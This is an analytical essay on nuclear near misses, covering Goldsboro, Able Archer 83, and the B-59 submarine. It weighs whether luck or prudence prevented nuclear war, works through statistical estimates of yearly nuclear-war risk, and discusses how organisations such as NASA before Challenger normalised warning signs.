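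Tertrais replies most directly in a letter to the journal Inference. He argues that technical, procedural and human barriers worked, and that luck isn't needed to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Several leaders toyed with using one, but in his view none came close to giving the order. He thinks the best explanation for this record is that the tens of thousands of people who have had charge of nuclear weapons took exceptional care. His one concession is the Cuban crisis, especially the submarine B-59, though he asks why firing a nuclear torpedo would inevitably have led to the extinction of life on Earth.

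The two sides agree about much of what happened but differ over what would have happened with someone else on duty. Petrov, for instance, was covering a supervisor's shift on the night of the false alarm, which Lewis and colleagues would see as luck. But if most officers with his training would also have doubted a five-missile attack, it mattered little that he was on duty.

Historians can rarely test whether someone else would have decided differently, because usually only one person faces the decision. In the American false alarms, however, officers at separate command posts all came to doubt the warnings within minutes, which supports Tertrais's view. The B-59 incident fits the view of Lewis and colleagues better, since even the surviving captains disagreed about what Savitsky would have done.

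Some of the dispute is about facts. Lewis and colleagues write that in November 1979 NORAD could confirm the alarm was false only because it had access to a particular radar system. Defence Secretary Brown wrote in a memorandum that officers at two other posts had also checked the sensors and seen no attack. If Brown was right, several safeguards worked, not just one. His memorandum is the better evidence because it was written at the time.

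Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. *How to think about nuclear crises* (2019) describes the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that fear of nuclear weapons discourages states from escalating at every level of a crisis. People who believe this will see leaders' terror of what comes next as another barrier behind every one that failed, while those who doubt it will think that a crisis can get out of control before such fear has any effect.

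In *How Dangerous?*, the historian Gavin (2020) doubts that anyone can yet choose between such explanations. He thinks much of the alarm about nuclear weapons is exaggerated. But he also points out that historians have read millions of pages on the First World War and still disagree about its causes, and that a war that did not happen is harder to explain. His caution applies equally to the claim that luck prevented nuclear war and the claim that prudence did.

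The two sides' conclusions are less opposed than the titles of their papers suggest. Lewis and colleagues say that the probability of inadvertent use is above zero and higher than most people had thought. Tertrais accepts that an error could start a war, and asks whether the risk is small enough to accept for the benefits of deterrence. He compares it to the risk commuters accept when they drive to work. The comparison is weak, because commuters choose the trip and get most of the benefit, whereas a nuclear war would also kill people in countries that never chose to rely on the weapons.

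### Goldsboro: two bombs and a switch

On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Each had a yield of 4 megatons, more than 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

Sandia, the American laboratory responsible for much of the safety equipment in nuclear weapons, examined the bombs and wrote two reports the next month. The National Security Archive published nearly complete versions in 2022. The reports show that the two bombs failed to detonate for different reasons.

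On the first bomb, the break-up pulled out safety pins and the lanyards that connected the weapon to the cockpit. The bomb then behaved much as if the crew had dropped it on a target. Its parachute opened and its battery came on. The sequence stopped because the arm/safe switch, which the crew would have had to turn before an attack, was still set to "safe."

Many accounts, including a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2013), say that three of the bomb's four safety devices failed. The figure comes from a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear safety at Sandia, but his wording was more precise. According to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013), Jones wrote that one device was not effective in the air, that the break-up defeated two more, and that one remained. So only two devices failed, because the first was never a barrier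 in a fall.

The correction makes little difference to how close the bomb came to exploding, since a single switch remained on either count. *Final switch Goldsboro 1961* (2013), a blog post by the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains that Jones wrote the memo to assess a popular account of the accident and found major errors in it, including an exaggerated yield. Jones still concluded that one "simple, dynamo-technology, low-voltage switch" had stood between the country and a major catastrophe.

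The second bomb's parachute never opened, so the arming process went no further, and the bomb buried itself in a muddy field. The encyclopedia article *1961 Goldsboro B-52 crash* says the bomb disposal team found its arm/safe switch damaged and in the "arm" position. The switch may have turned on impact or earlier, during the break-up, and its position afterward cannot show which. If it turned during the break-up, the type of switch that protected the first bomb was less dependable than it looked, and the second bomb was safe only because its parachute failed.

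Tertrais could fairly count the first bomb as a success for technical barriers, since the switch was in its normal position and worked as designed, not by chance. But a barrier can work and still leave too small a safety margin. Lewis and colleagues report that in 1955 the US Army proposed limiting the acceptable risk of an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion in the United States to one in 100,000 per year. If a crash like Goldsboro happened there only once every ten years, meeting that limit would require the last switch to fail in no more than one such crash in 10,000. Jones thought a short circuit during a break-up could credibly have armed the bomb, and he judged this model of bomb unsafe for bombers that flew on constant alert.

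Goldsboro therefore came close to a nuclear explosion on American soil, but it was much further from nuclear war. The Air Force knew that one of its own bombers was in trouble, and a single explosion beneath it would not have looked much like a Soviet attack. Chatham House left the crash out of its survey, while Baum and colleagues included it. Both choices make sense given what each was counting.

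### Able Archer 83

Six weeks after Petrov's false alarm, NATO practised the procedures for starting a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, held from November 7 to 11, 1983. In the scenario, which played out only in messages between headquarters, an enemy modelled on the Soviet bloc had invaded western Europe and NATO commanders asked for permission to use nuclear weapons.

Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981, in a programme called RYAN. One fear was that NATO would hide its preparations behind an exercise. Lewis and colleagues list several features of the 1983 exercises that could have looked suspicious, including a new message format, the movement of commanders to their wartime headquarters, and an earlier airlift of 19,000 American soldiers under radio silence. On November 5, Moscow told KGB officers in London to look out for military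 alerts and new channels of communication. A few days later, Soviet cables mistakenly reported an alert at American bases.

Some Americans saw the risk beforehand. Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, later said he had serious misgivings about holding such a realistic drill when relations were so tense. Lewis and colleagues write that these misgivings led planners to drop Reagan from the exercise, though they note that people dispute whether he was ever meant to take part.

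During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and documents released in 2021 indicate that crews began loading nuclear weapons onto aircraft. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, advised against responding with an American alert. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet forces stood down.

American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders had not believed a war was imminent. Perroots disagreed with how the agencies had handled the episode, and his complaint helped prompt a new review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers. In a report finished in February 1990 and declassified in 2015, the board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put its relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger. It considered Perroots's advice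 fortunate but poorly informed, since he did not know how frightened the Soviets might be.

Some historians deny that NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 caused a serious war scare. Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that RYAN, the Soviet program for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was far from operational at the time, so it could hardly have convinced anyone that an attack was coming. He found that Warsaw Pact observers followed the exercise calmly. NATO held it every year, and Soviet intelligence knew a good deal about it.

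The two accounts draw on different records. The 1990 board had American intelligence about what Soviet units did, but had to infer what Soviet leaders thought. Miles had reports from inside the Soviet alliance, but historians still lack access to much of the Soviet General Staff's material. Both accounts could be largely right, because a commander might arm some aircraft as a precaution while his political leaders expected nothing to happen.

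The present evidence supports the aircraft alert well, but not the claim that Soviet leaders were about to strike first. The main danger was that each side would respond to the other's alert with a higher one. Perroots's restraint prevented the first step, but several more would have had to follow before a war. His decision fits neither theory neatly. He was prudent, as Tertrais would expect, and he broke no rule, but he did not know the most important fact about the situation, so he was partly lucky to choose correctly.

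Able Archer also shows how quickly a survey can go out of date. Lewis and colleagues wrote before the release of the 1990 review, and Tertrais wrote before the release of the documents on the loaded aircraft.

### Who keeps the records

Every survey depends on what governments and witnesses have chosen to disclose. The Chatham House list contains no cases from China, France or North Korea. Lewis and colleagues warn readers not to take their absence as a sign of safety, and ask that Britain and the United States not be punished for releasing more information. Many Soviet cases became known only because the Soviet Union collapsed and its officers began to talk. China, which has had nuclear weapons since 1964, has had no comparable period of disclosure.

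Disclosure can also change how people understand an accident they already knew about. In December 1964, a small rocket fired by mistake in a missile silo in South Dakota, and a nuclear warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor. A Sandia report released in 2021 revealed that engineers had also feared that static electricity from the crane could set something off during the recovery.

Officials may keep near misses quiet to protect military secrets, avoid embarrassment or prevent trouble with allies. Lewis and colleagues cite the researcher Nate Jones, who found that American policymakers did not want NATO allies to hear that Able Archer might have raised the risk of war, in case some reconsidered accepting new American missiles. Bennett adds that leaders may never learn of some near misses, and that even the people who nearly caused an accident may not have noticed.

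Other people have reasons to exaggerate. A retired officer who describes a crisis decades later is often the only surviving witness to the good judgement he says he showed. Historians of the 1973 Israeli cabinet discussion rely mainly on the recollections of two men, both now dead, which became public decades afterwards. Governments may also want a crisis to look dangerous while it is happening. Lewis and colleagues note that Pakistan's strategy towards India depends on the possibility that a limited war could get out of hand, so alarming signals from the crises of 1999 and 2002, both on their list, may have been partly deliberate.

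Commentators have an interest as well. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* criticizes writers for selectively citing the warning that "we were just lucky" to support whatever policy they already prefer.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows how such a case might enter a future survey. After the ceasefire, President Trump said that the United States had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war." The Nautilus Institute's *How to assess nuclear threats in the twenty first century* contrasts his claim with papers by Indian and Pakistani analysts, who concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had. The analysts' account deserves more weight, because Trump claimed to have stopped the war and so had an obvious reason to describe it as nuclear.

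Their finding does not show that the risk was zero, because a nuclear war could begin by mistake without anyone threatening it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan on a day when nobody had made a threat. The launch was not a nuclear attack, and no war followed.

These biases do not simply cancel out, because secrecy hides whole incidents, while exaggeration mostly makes the known ones appear more dangerous. There could therefore have been more incidents than anyone now suspects, but fewer that came within one decision of war than is now believed.

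## Estimating a probability from near misses

Tertrais asks whether the risk of nuclear war is small enough to accept. Answering him requires a rough estimate of that risk, and near misses seem to offer a way to make one. The simplest model multiplies the number of near misses per year by the probability that a near miss leads to nuclear war.

### Fifty-nine near misses and no war

Baum and colleagues list 60 incidents from the first 72 years of nuclear weapons. Excluding the war of 1945, 59 are near misses, an average of 0.82 a year.

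None of the 59 led to nuclear war, so dividing wars by near misses gives a conversion probability of zero. That can't be right, just as a few safe trips don't show that a driver will never crash. Statisticians handle the problem with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible value seemed before anyone looked at the record. A uniform prior treats every conversion probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. They then give more weight to the values that fit the record better. After n near misses and no war, the weighted average is:

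average conversion probability = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

For 59 near misses this is 1 in 61, or 1.6 percent, and the yearly risk comes to about 1.3 percent. If the risk stayed at that level, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about one in eight over a decade and nearly three in four over a century.

If a sceptic removes every incident that did not seem serious, only five remain. The average conversion probability rises to 1 in 7, or 14 percent, but the rate of near misses falls to 0.07 a year, so the yearly risk is about 1.0 percent. Cutting the list to a twelfth of its length lowers the estimate by only a quarter.

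The reason is visible when the two factors are written together:

yearly risk ≈ (n ÷ 72) × 1 ÷ (n + 2) = (1 ÷ 72) × n ÷ (n + 2)

The number of near misses nearly cancels out of the estimate. A longer list means that near misses are more common, but also that each one is less likely to lead to war, since all of them ended peacefully. However long the list, the estimate never goes above 1 in 72, or 1.4 percent. Applying the same rule to 72 years without a nuclear war, ignoring near misses entirely, gives almost the same answer, 1 in 74.

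Even the 1 in the numerator comes from the prior. A uniform prior in effect adds two imaginary near misses to the record, one of which led to war. The estimate of about one percent a year is therefore roughly one imaginary war spread over 72 years. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, in effect adds only half an imaginary war, which halves the estimate to 0.7 percent. Under the uniform prior, the middle 90 percent range for the yearly risk runs from 0.07 to 4 percent, a nearly 60-fold difference.

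The count matters much more if the conversion probability is known from some other source. If it were 1 in 100 for every incident, 59 near misses would imply a yearly risk of 0.8 percent, and five would imply 0.07 percent. Bennett expects a fuller list of near misses to help establish a lower bound on nuclear risk, because the true number of near misses must be higher than the known one. A fuller list does put a lower bound on how often near misses happen, but not on the risk of war, because every newly discovered near miss also ended without war.

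One nuclear war in 72 years suggests a rate of 1 in 72 a year. Baum and colleagues argue that near misses suggest a higher rate, because there might have been more wars if some incidents had gone differently. The argument holds only if some of those incidents had a substantial chance of going differently, and Baum and colleagues decline to estimate that chance.

The simple model also gives a computer fault the same chance of leading to war as the Cuban missile crisis. Suppose instead that 54 of the 59 near misses each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a war, and the other five each had a 1 in 10 chance. The five would then account for about 99 percent of the danger, and the estimate would depend far more on which incidents were judged serious than on how many were listed. Reclassifying one of the five as minor would cut the total by about a fifth, while adding a hundred minor alarms would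 raise it by only about 2 percent.

### Ratios borrowed from industry

Industrial accidents are far more common than nuclear wars, so some people who study catastrophic risk have borrowed ratios from industry. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked in insurance, proposed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. According to *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises*, the ratio came from 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused major or fatal injuries and 48,334 caused minor ones.

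*Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for Indian intensive care units, points out that many safety managers treat Heinrich's ratio as a law, although it was only an estimate. The foundry study used the ratio to estimate how often sand casting explosions happen. It found one explosion in China since 2001 and assumed that there had been another 329 less harmful ones. Its estimated frequency, 1.25 in 1,000 per year, matches 330 explosions among 24,000 foundries over 11 years. The one recorded explosion would give a figure 330 times lower, so nearly all of the result comes from the ratio.

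More than 30 years after Heinrich, Frank Bird analysed 1,753,498 accidents and got different numbers. The pyramid associated with his work has 600 events at the bottom, then 30, then 10 minor injuries, and one major injury at the top. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* labels the 600 as unsafe acts and the 30 as near misses. Safety manuals more often label the 600 as near misses and the 30 as cases of property damage. The number of near misses per major injury is therefore either 30 or 600, depending on the label.

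Individual workplaces can also be far from the average. Over three years, the chemical plants described in *Improving Safety through Non-Technical Skills in Chemical Plants* had 11 injuries that needed first aid, seven that cost working time, and no severe ones. If the seven count as major injuries in Heinrich's sense, there were fewer than two minor injuries for each major one, compared with 29 in Heinrich's ratio. The difference may be due to chance, since the numbers are so small, or workers may not have reported minor injuries.

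Researchers disagree about whether a ratio of this kind means much. *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* describes critics who blame accidents on poor management rather than the unsafe acts at the bottom of the pyramid. It also cites researchers who used workplace accident statistics to confirm the pyramid theory. Both groups may be right about different workplaces.

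For nuclear war, the usual proposed ratio is one catastrophe per 100 near misses. With 59 near misses in 72 years, that gives the yearly risk of 0.8 percent calculated above. But published industrial ratios range from about 50 to about 3,000 near misses per accident, which would put the yearly risk between 0.03 and 1.6 percent. That range is about as wide as the one from the uniform prior, so using industrial ratios barely narrows the estimate.

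Defenders of 1 in 100 deliberately choose a figure near the dangerous end. They argue that if several kinds of near miss have different conversion probabilities, the most dangerous kind will cause most of the catastrophes. That argument is sound when the kinds are known and one of them has a conversion probability of 1 in 100, but it is no reason to think that nuclear near misses are that kind.

There is also little reason to expect the ratio of false missile alarms to wars to match the ratio of dropped tools to injuries. Whether a falling hammer hits someone depends mostly on where people happen to be standing. A false alarm leads to war only if several people believe it and a leader orders an attack. They all know what is at stake, which could make them far more careful than a worker on a ladder, but they have only minutes to decide and no experience with real attacks.

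The absence of war rules out some combinations of conversion probability and number of near misses. If the conversion probability is 1 in 100, the chance of getting through 59 near misses without a war is 55 percent, which is consistent with the record. But some people who use this ratio also think that only about a tenth of nuclear near misses are known. That would mean there were about 590, and the chance of getting through all of them without a war would have been about 1 in 400. Either there were far fewer unknown near misses than this estimate implies, or most of them were much less dangerous.

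### Breaking the path to war into steps

Engineers who assess nuclear reactors have a similar problem, because meltdowns are too rare to give a reliable frequency. They divide an accident into steps, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. Hellman (2012), an electrical engineer at Stanford, applied this method to nuclear deterrence in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*. He divided one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, into four steps: an event occurs that could start a major crisis, the event does start one, someone uses a nuclear weapon, and the use of that weapon leads to full-scale war.

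Baum and colleagues give the inputs from Hellman's 2008 paper. He counted three possible initiating events in 50 years: the Cuban crisis itself, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's plans for missile defence in eastern Europe. That is 0.06 a year. One of the three became a major crisis, so the second step has a probability of one third. The last two have no record, and Hellman gave each a range from 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying the low values together, and then the high ones, gives:

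0.06 × 0.33 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.0002

0.06 × 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005

The yearly risk of full-scale war by this route is therefore between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. Hellman compares it to the risk of living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure per year. He regards the result as a lower bound because he left out every other way a nuclear war could start.

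Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should also have used ranges for the first two steps, since three events are a very small sample and there could easily have been one or five. The objection is fair, but the number of initiating events doesn't affect his result. If one of them became a crisis, the rate is one crisis in 50 years, however many events there were. The number of near misses cancels out here too, this time exactly, so his estimate depends on a single crisis and two judgements about what might have followed it.

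Those judgements rely partly on accounts from participants in the Cuban crisis, who disagreed about the risk. Bundy put the risk of nuclear war at about one in a hundred at most, which matches the bottom of Hellman's range (10 percent of 10 percent, or one percent). Kennedy's much higher estimate was for war of any kind, so it does not match either step exactly.

Hellman points out that this kind of analysis has improved safety in nuclear reactors, space systems and the disposal of chemical munitions. Engineers in those fields can test a valve thousands of times to measure how often it sticks, but nobody can run the last two steps of a nuclear crisis as a test. The method may still show which step is easiest to make safer, even without an accurate estimate of the total probability.

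In the appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) examine a different route to nuclear war, in which one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires back. They follow the alarm through the three stages of American warning conferences to a decision to launch, and assume that Russia has a similar process.

Hart and Goldwater's published counts help estimate the early steps in such a model but not the last two. Their 147 possible threats in 18 months come to about 98 a year, of which 2.7 percent, or about 2.7 a year, led to a threat assessment conference. There are no data on what share of those conferences would reach the president or on what a president would do. If each of those two steps had a probability of 1 in 100, the yearly risk of war would be about 0.03 percent. If each had a probability of 1 in 10, the risk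 would be 2.7 percent, about a hundred times higher.

The early steps would also change in a crisis. In normal times, only a high-confidence warning leads to a missile attack conference. During high tension between the United States and Russia, Barrett and colleagues write, a positive signal from one type of sensor would be enough, and losing a sensor to what looked like enemy action would count as a signal. In a crisis, they therefore treat a display conference that nobody can resolve as equal to a threat assessment conference. At the rate of 1979 and 1980, a crisis lasting thirteen days, as in 1962, would include three or four possible threats.

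Barrett and colleagues also allow for a terrorist nuclear explosion that a government blames on another state. There is no historical record from which to estimate this risk either. In 2006, Matthew Bunn estimated a yearly rate of 3.4 percent for nuclear terrorism, though he offered this as one reasonable figure, not a definitive one. At that rate, the chance of no attack in 20 years would be even, so the absence of one since 2006 is only weak evidence against his estimate.

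The model that Baum and colleagues published in 2018 is the broadest, with 14 scenarios. Six begin with a real conflict, which can be a crisis, a proxy war, or a war in which at least one of the main belligerents has nuclear weapons. Each type of conflict can escalate on purpose or by accident. The other eight scenarios begin with a false belief that a nuclear attack has already happened. Four of these involve an actual explosion, such as an accident or a terrorist bomb, and four involve false alarms. Eleven of the 14 scenarios need some kind of mistake. Baum and colleagues found no historical incidents for two scenarios, accidental escalation in a proxy war and an accidental explosion on foreign soil, though both are still possible.

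They give no total because they think any figure would require too much guesswork. But the structure of the model shows why an average for all years can mislead. International tension makes alarms and conflicts more frequent and makes each one more likely to lead to war. If a crisis multiplied both the frequency and the likelihood by ten, the risk during it would be 100 times the usual level, so two weeks of crisis would carry as much risk as almost four calm years.

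Alfano (2026), in *When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, uses nuclear near misses to ask how long technological civilisations survive. He counts only eight incidents, seven of them during the Cold War, which he dates from 1950 to 1991. He divides the count by the share of all incidents he thinks historians know about, then multiplies by an assumed probability that an incident leads to nuclear war. That probability is 0.4 percent in his optimistic case, 1.1 percent in his moderate case and 3 percent in his pessimistic case. The resulting yearly risks of nuclear war are 0.11, 0.38 and 1.55 percent.

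Alfano says these results reflect his assumptions much more than the data, and a simple check supports him. The chance of getting through the Cold War without nuclear war was 53 percent on the pessimistic figure and 95 percent on the optimistic one. The peaceful outcome therefore favours the optimistic figure by less than two to one, even though the two risks differ by a factor of almost 14.

Some experts have given higher figures for recent years. Hellman (2022), in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, compared the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to one round of Russian roulette every 15 years, and the risk during the war to one round every year. With a six-chamber revolver, that would be about 1.1 percent a year before the invasion and 17 percent after it. Even at 17 percent a year, there was a 58 percent chance that the war would pass its third anniversary without nuclear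 use, as it did.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Yearly risk of nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| 59 near misses, uniform prior | All conversion probabilities equally likely at first | 1.3% |
| 5 near misses, uniform prior | The same | 1.0% |
| 59 near misses, industrial ratio | One war per 100 near misses | 0.8% |
| Hellman, 2008 | One crisis in 50 years, with a 1 to 25% chance of full-scale war | 0.02–0.5% |
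| Hellman, 2022 | Judgement, read as a six-chamber revolver | 1.1% before the Ukraine war, 17% during it |
| Alfano, Cold War | 0.4, 1.1 or 3% of incidents lead to war | 0.11, 0.38 or 1.55% |

Several of these figures are close to one percent, but they don't confirm one another. They all rely on the same few decades without a nuclear war, and none uses an independent measurement of the conversion probability. They also cover different events. Hellman's 2008 figure is for full-scale war by one route between two countries, while Baum and colleagues count any nuclear attack by one state on another. A yearly risk of one in a million would be hard to defend after the events of October 1962, and a steady yearly risk of 10 percent would give only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of 72 years without a nuclear war. The choice of a figure between those limits depends mostly on judgement.

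### The anthropic shadow

All of these calculations treat the absence of nuclear war as ordinary evidence about its probability. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that the absence of the worst disasters from history can't be treated this way. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no surviving record can include one. They called the missing part of history the anthropic shadow, and concluded that people who rely on the historical record will underestimate the probability of such disasters.

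Imagine two groups of 1,000 planets on which nuclear war would kill everyone. The yearly risk of war is 1 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second. After 72 years, about 485 planets in the first group and about 25 in the second still have historians, all of whom report that there has never been a nuclear war. On this argument, a historian who reads such a report learns nothing about which group the planet belongs to.

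The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this selection effect biases estimates from the historical record. The example suggests one reason to doubt that it does. A historian who doesn't know which group the planet belongs to still knows that it has survived, and survival is about 20 times as common in the safer group. That is a good reason to think the planet is probably one of the safer ones, so survival counts as evidence in the usual way and no correction is needed.

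The dispute is about whether people can use their own survival as evidence, given that they could not have observed the alternative. A well-known thought experiment suggests that they can. A prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen could never have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they had missed on purpose. Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that the historian's case is different, because only planets with survivors have anyone to ask the question. Philosophers have not settled whether the two cases are alike.

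In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) conclude from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. They then asked whether survivors' bias could have made that limit too low. In their models, humans could make such an estimate only after some further development, such as language or science. If that development came by chance in a single step, correcting for the bias raised the limit by less than a factor of two, however long the step usually took.

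In a very dangerous world, the few observers who survived long enough to ask about the risk would mostly have reached that point early, so they would look back on a short history. The selection bias became severe only if observers needed a long and nearly fixed time to appear, because then every observer would see a long record whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible, since evolution and culture both depend partly on chance.

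They offer no similar limit for nuclear war, which our ancestors never faced, but their reasoning partly applies to it. Throughout the period since 1945, there have been people able to count the years. If the risk were very high, most of those who made the count would have done so in the early years, so finding 72 years without nuclear war would still be some evidence of a lower risk.

The anthropic shadow also hides only catastrophes that would leave no one to record them. People would survive a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, or a single nuclear torpedo fired in the Atlantic, so the absence of such events since 1945 is straightforward evidence about their probability. Alfano goes too far when he writes that worlds where B-59 fired its torpedo produced no observers to compile lists of near misses. The firing might have led only to a limited exchange, and he himself distinguishes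 the collapse of a civilisation from the death of everyone in it.

Near misses can reveal some of the risk that the shadow hides, because people survive to record them even when the disaster itself would have left no witnesses. If the two groups of planets had the same conversion probability of 1 in 100, historians on the safer planets would find about one near miss a year, and those on the more dangerous planets about five. They could tell the groups apart without having seen a war. But if near misses were equally common in both groups and only the conversion probability differed, the historians' lists of near misses would look alike.

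### Counting catastrophes that happened

Another approach starts from disasters that did kill very many people. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1 percent of the world's population within a decade, which gives a base rate of about 2 percent a year.

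More severe events were rarer, roughly in proportion to their severity. Steinhardt estimates that an event that kills 10 percent of humanity has a base rate of 0.2 percent a year, and therefore about a 5 percent chance of happening in the next 25 years.

These figures are better grounded than the nuclear ones because they are based on counts of deaths rather than guesses about what nearly happened. But Steinhardt suspects that the lists miss many older events, because the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. The world has also been unusually calm since about 1960. The first half of the twentieth century had nine large famines and five major wars by his looser standard of one death per 1,000 people, and the second half had one of each. A forecast for the coming decades depends heavily on whether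 that calm will last.

The pattern also can't continue to the very worst events. If an event that kills 1 percent of humanity comes once in 50 years and one that kills 10 percent comes once in 500, the same rule would put human extinction at once in 5,000 years. Most of Steinhardt's catastrophes were famines and epidemics, which people have always faced, so at that rate humanity would have been very unlikely to last 200,000 years. At some death toll between 10 percent and 100 percent of humanity, catastrophes must become rarer much faster than the rule predicts, but nobody can tell from the record where that happens for nuclear war.

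Steinhardt also uses the record to answer people who think modern technology makes old base rates irrelevant. He argues that technology alone can't have raised the risk far above the historical rate, because people have developed a great many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe by his definition. He would look instead for technologies that resemble the past causes of mass death. Those causes were global in scale, like changes in climate, could spread, like diseases, or involved large groups acting together, as in wars. He therefore worries about nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI, which can copy itself and may learn to coordinate.

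This usefully corrects the idea that every powerful invention adds to the risk of catastrophe. But most of the technologies in his count, from the plough to the telephone, had no obvious way to kill 1 percent of humanity, so their safety is weak evidence about the few that do. Those few are also recent. Even if nuclear weapons had doubled the base rate for events that kill a tenth of humanity, from 0.2 to 0.4 percent a year, there would be about an 85 percent chance that they had not caused one since 1945.

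## Whether organisations learn from near misses

Estimates based on past near misses usually assume that the next one will be about as dangerous as the last. Later near misses should be less dangerous if organisations repair the faults that earlier ones expose, but the danger may grow if organisations take each near miss as proof of safety.

### Luck that looks like success

*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) describes an experiment in which students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated the manager of a fictional space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or ran into a problem and survived by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. An organisation that judges its managers this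 way gives them little reason to investigate a near miss.

A second experiment tested what people do after a near miss. Participants had to decide whether to keep driving a rover on Mars when a dust storm threatened. All of them saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group was more likely to keep driving. Dillon and Tinsley attribute the difference to the risk that people feel, which they distinguish from the risk that people calculate.

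Sandman's point that a run of escapes can be evidence of safety applies less here, because the participants already had failure data. If a storm is known to disable two in five rovers, three in a row would still get through about one time in five, so three escapes are a poor reason to change the estimate.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Participants considered scenarios involving a hurricane threatening their home, a cruise in hurricane season and a storm approaching an oil rig. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. For example, a household that has sat out three hurricanes may stay for the fourth,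 but may leave if reminded that a tree nearly hit the roof last time.

In these experiments, individuals made decisions about imagined hazards. A real organisation has records and specialists that could correct a mistaken feeling of safety. But in the first experiment, NASA staff made the same mistake as students despite their expertise. Presenting every near miss as a disaster that almost happened may also lead people to spend money on dangers that a reliable barrier already controls.

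### The O-rings

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, and engineers had found damaged ones after earlier flights, beginning with the second shuttle mission in 1981.

*Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report, explains how NASA came to accept the damage. On one flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The bridge has no safety factor, because its designers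 did not expect the beam to crack at all. The designers of the O-rings had not expected erosion either, and nobody knew why some flights caused more of it than others.

NASA staff had also fitted a mathematical model of the erosion to earlier results. Some of those results were twice what the model predicted, and others were half. Erosion twice as deep as predicted would therefore have been unsurprising, even if the model had no other flaws.

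NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the first 24 flights had a 79 percent chance of all returning safely, and if the managers were right, they were almost certain to. The safe returns were therefore weak evidence for the managers' figure, favouring it by less than 1.3 to 1. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

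Feynman found that the rules for the shuttle's main engines had loosened in a similar way. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. NASA found cracks in many blades, and some of its staff then argued that only a completely broken blade should count. By that definition no engine had failed, and the cracks counted as a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). People see something the design does not allow, analyse it, judge it acceptable and use that decision as the starting point for the next one. Feynman thought NASA's managers had exaggerated the shuttle's safety to the point of fantasy. Vaughan found that engineers had also accepted the O-ring damage, usually while following the rules and recording their reasons. The records Feynman quotes fit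 her account of the O-rings, though the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is hard to explain without some wishful thinking. If Vaughan is right, replacing a few managers would not have solved the problem.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against flying in the cold. The worst damage had followed the coldest launch, at 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice, partly because a warm launch had also caused damage, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. The two groups mainly discussed the near misses, the flights with damaged rings, which on their own showed no clear link to temperature. When the commission later included the flights without damage, it found that rings had been damaged on all four launches below 65°F but on only three of about 20 warmer ones.

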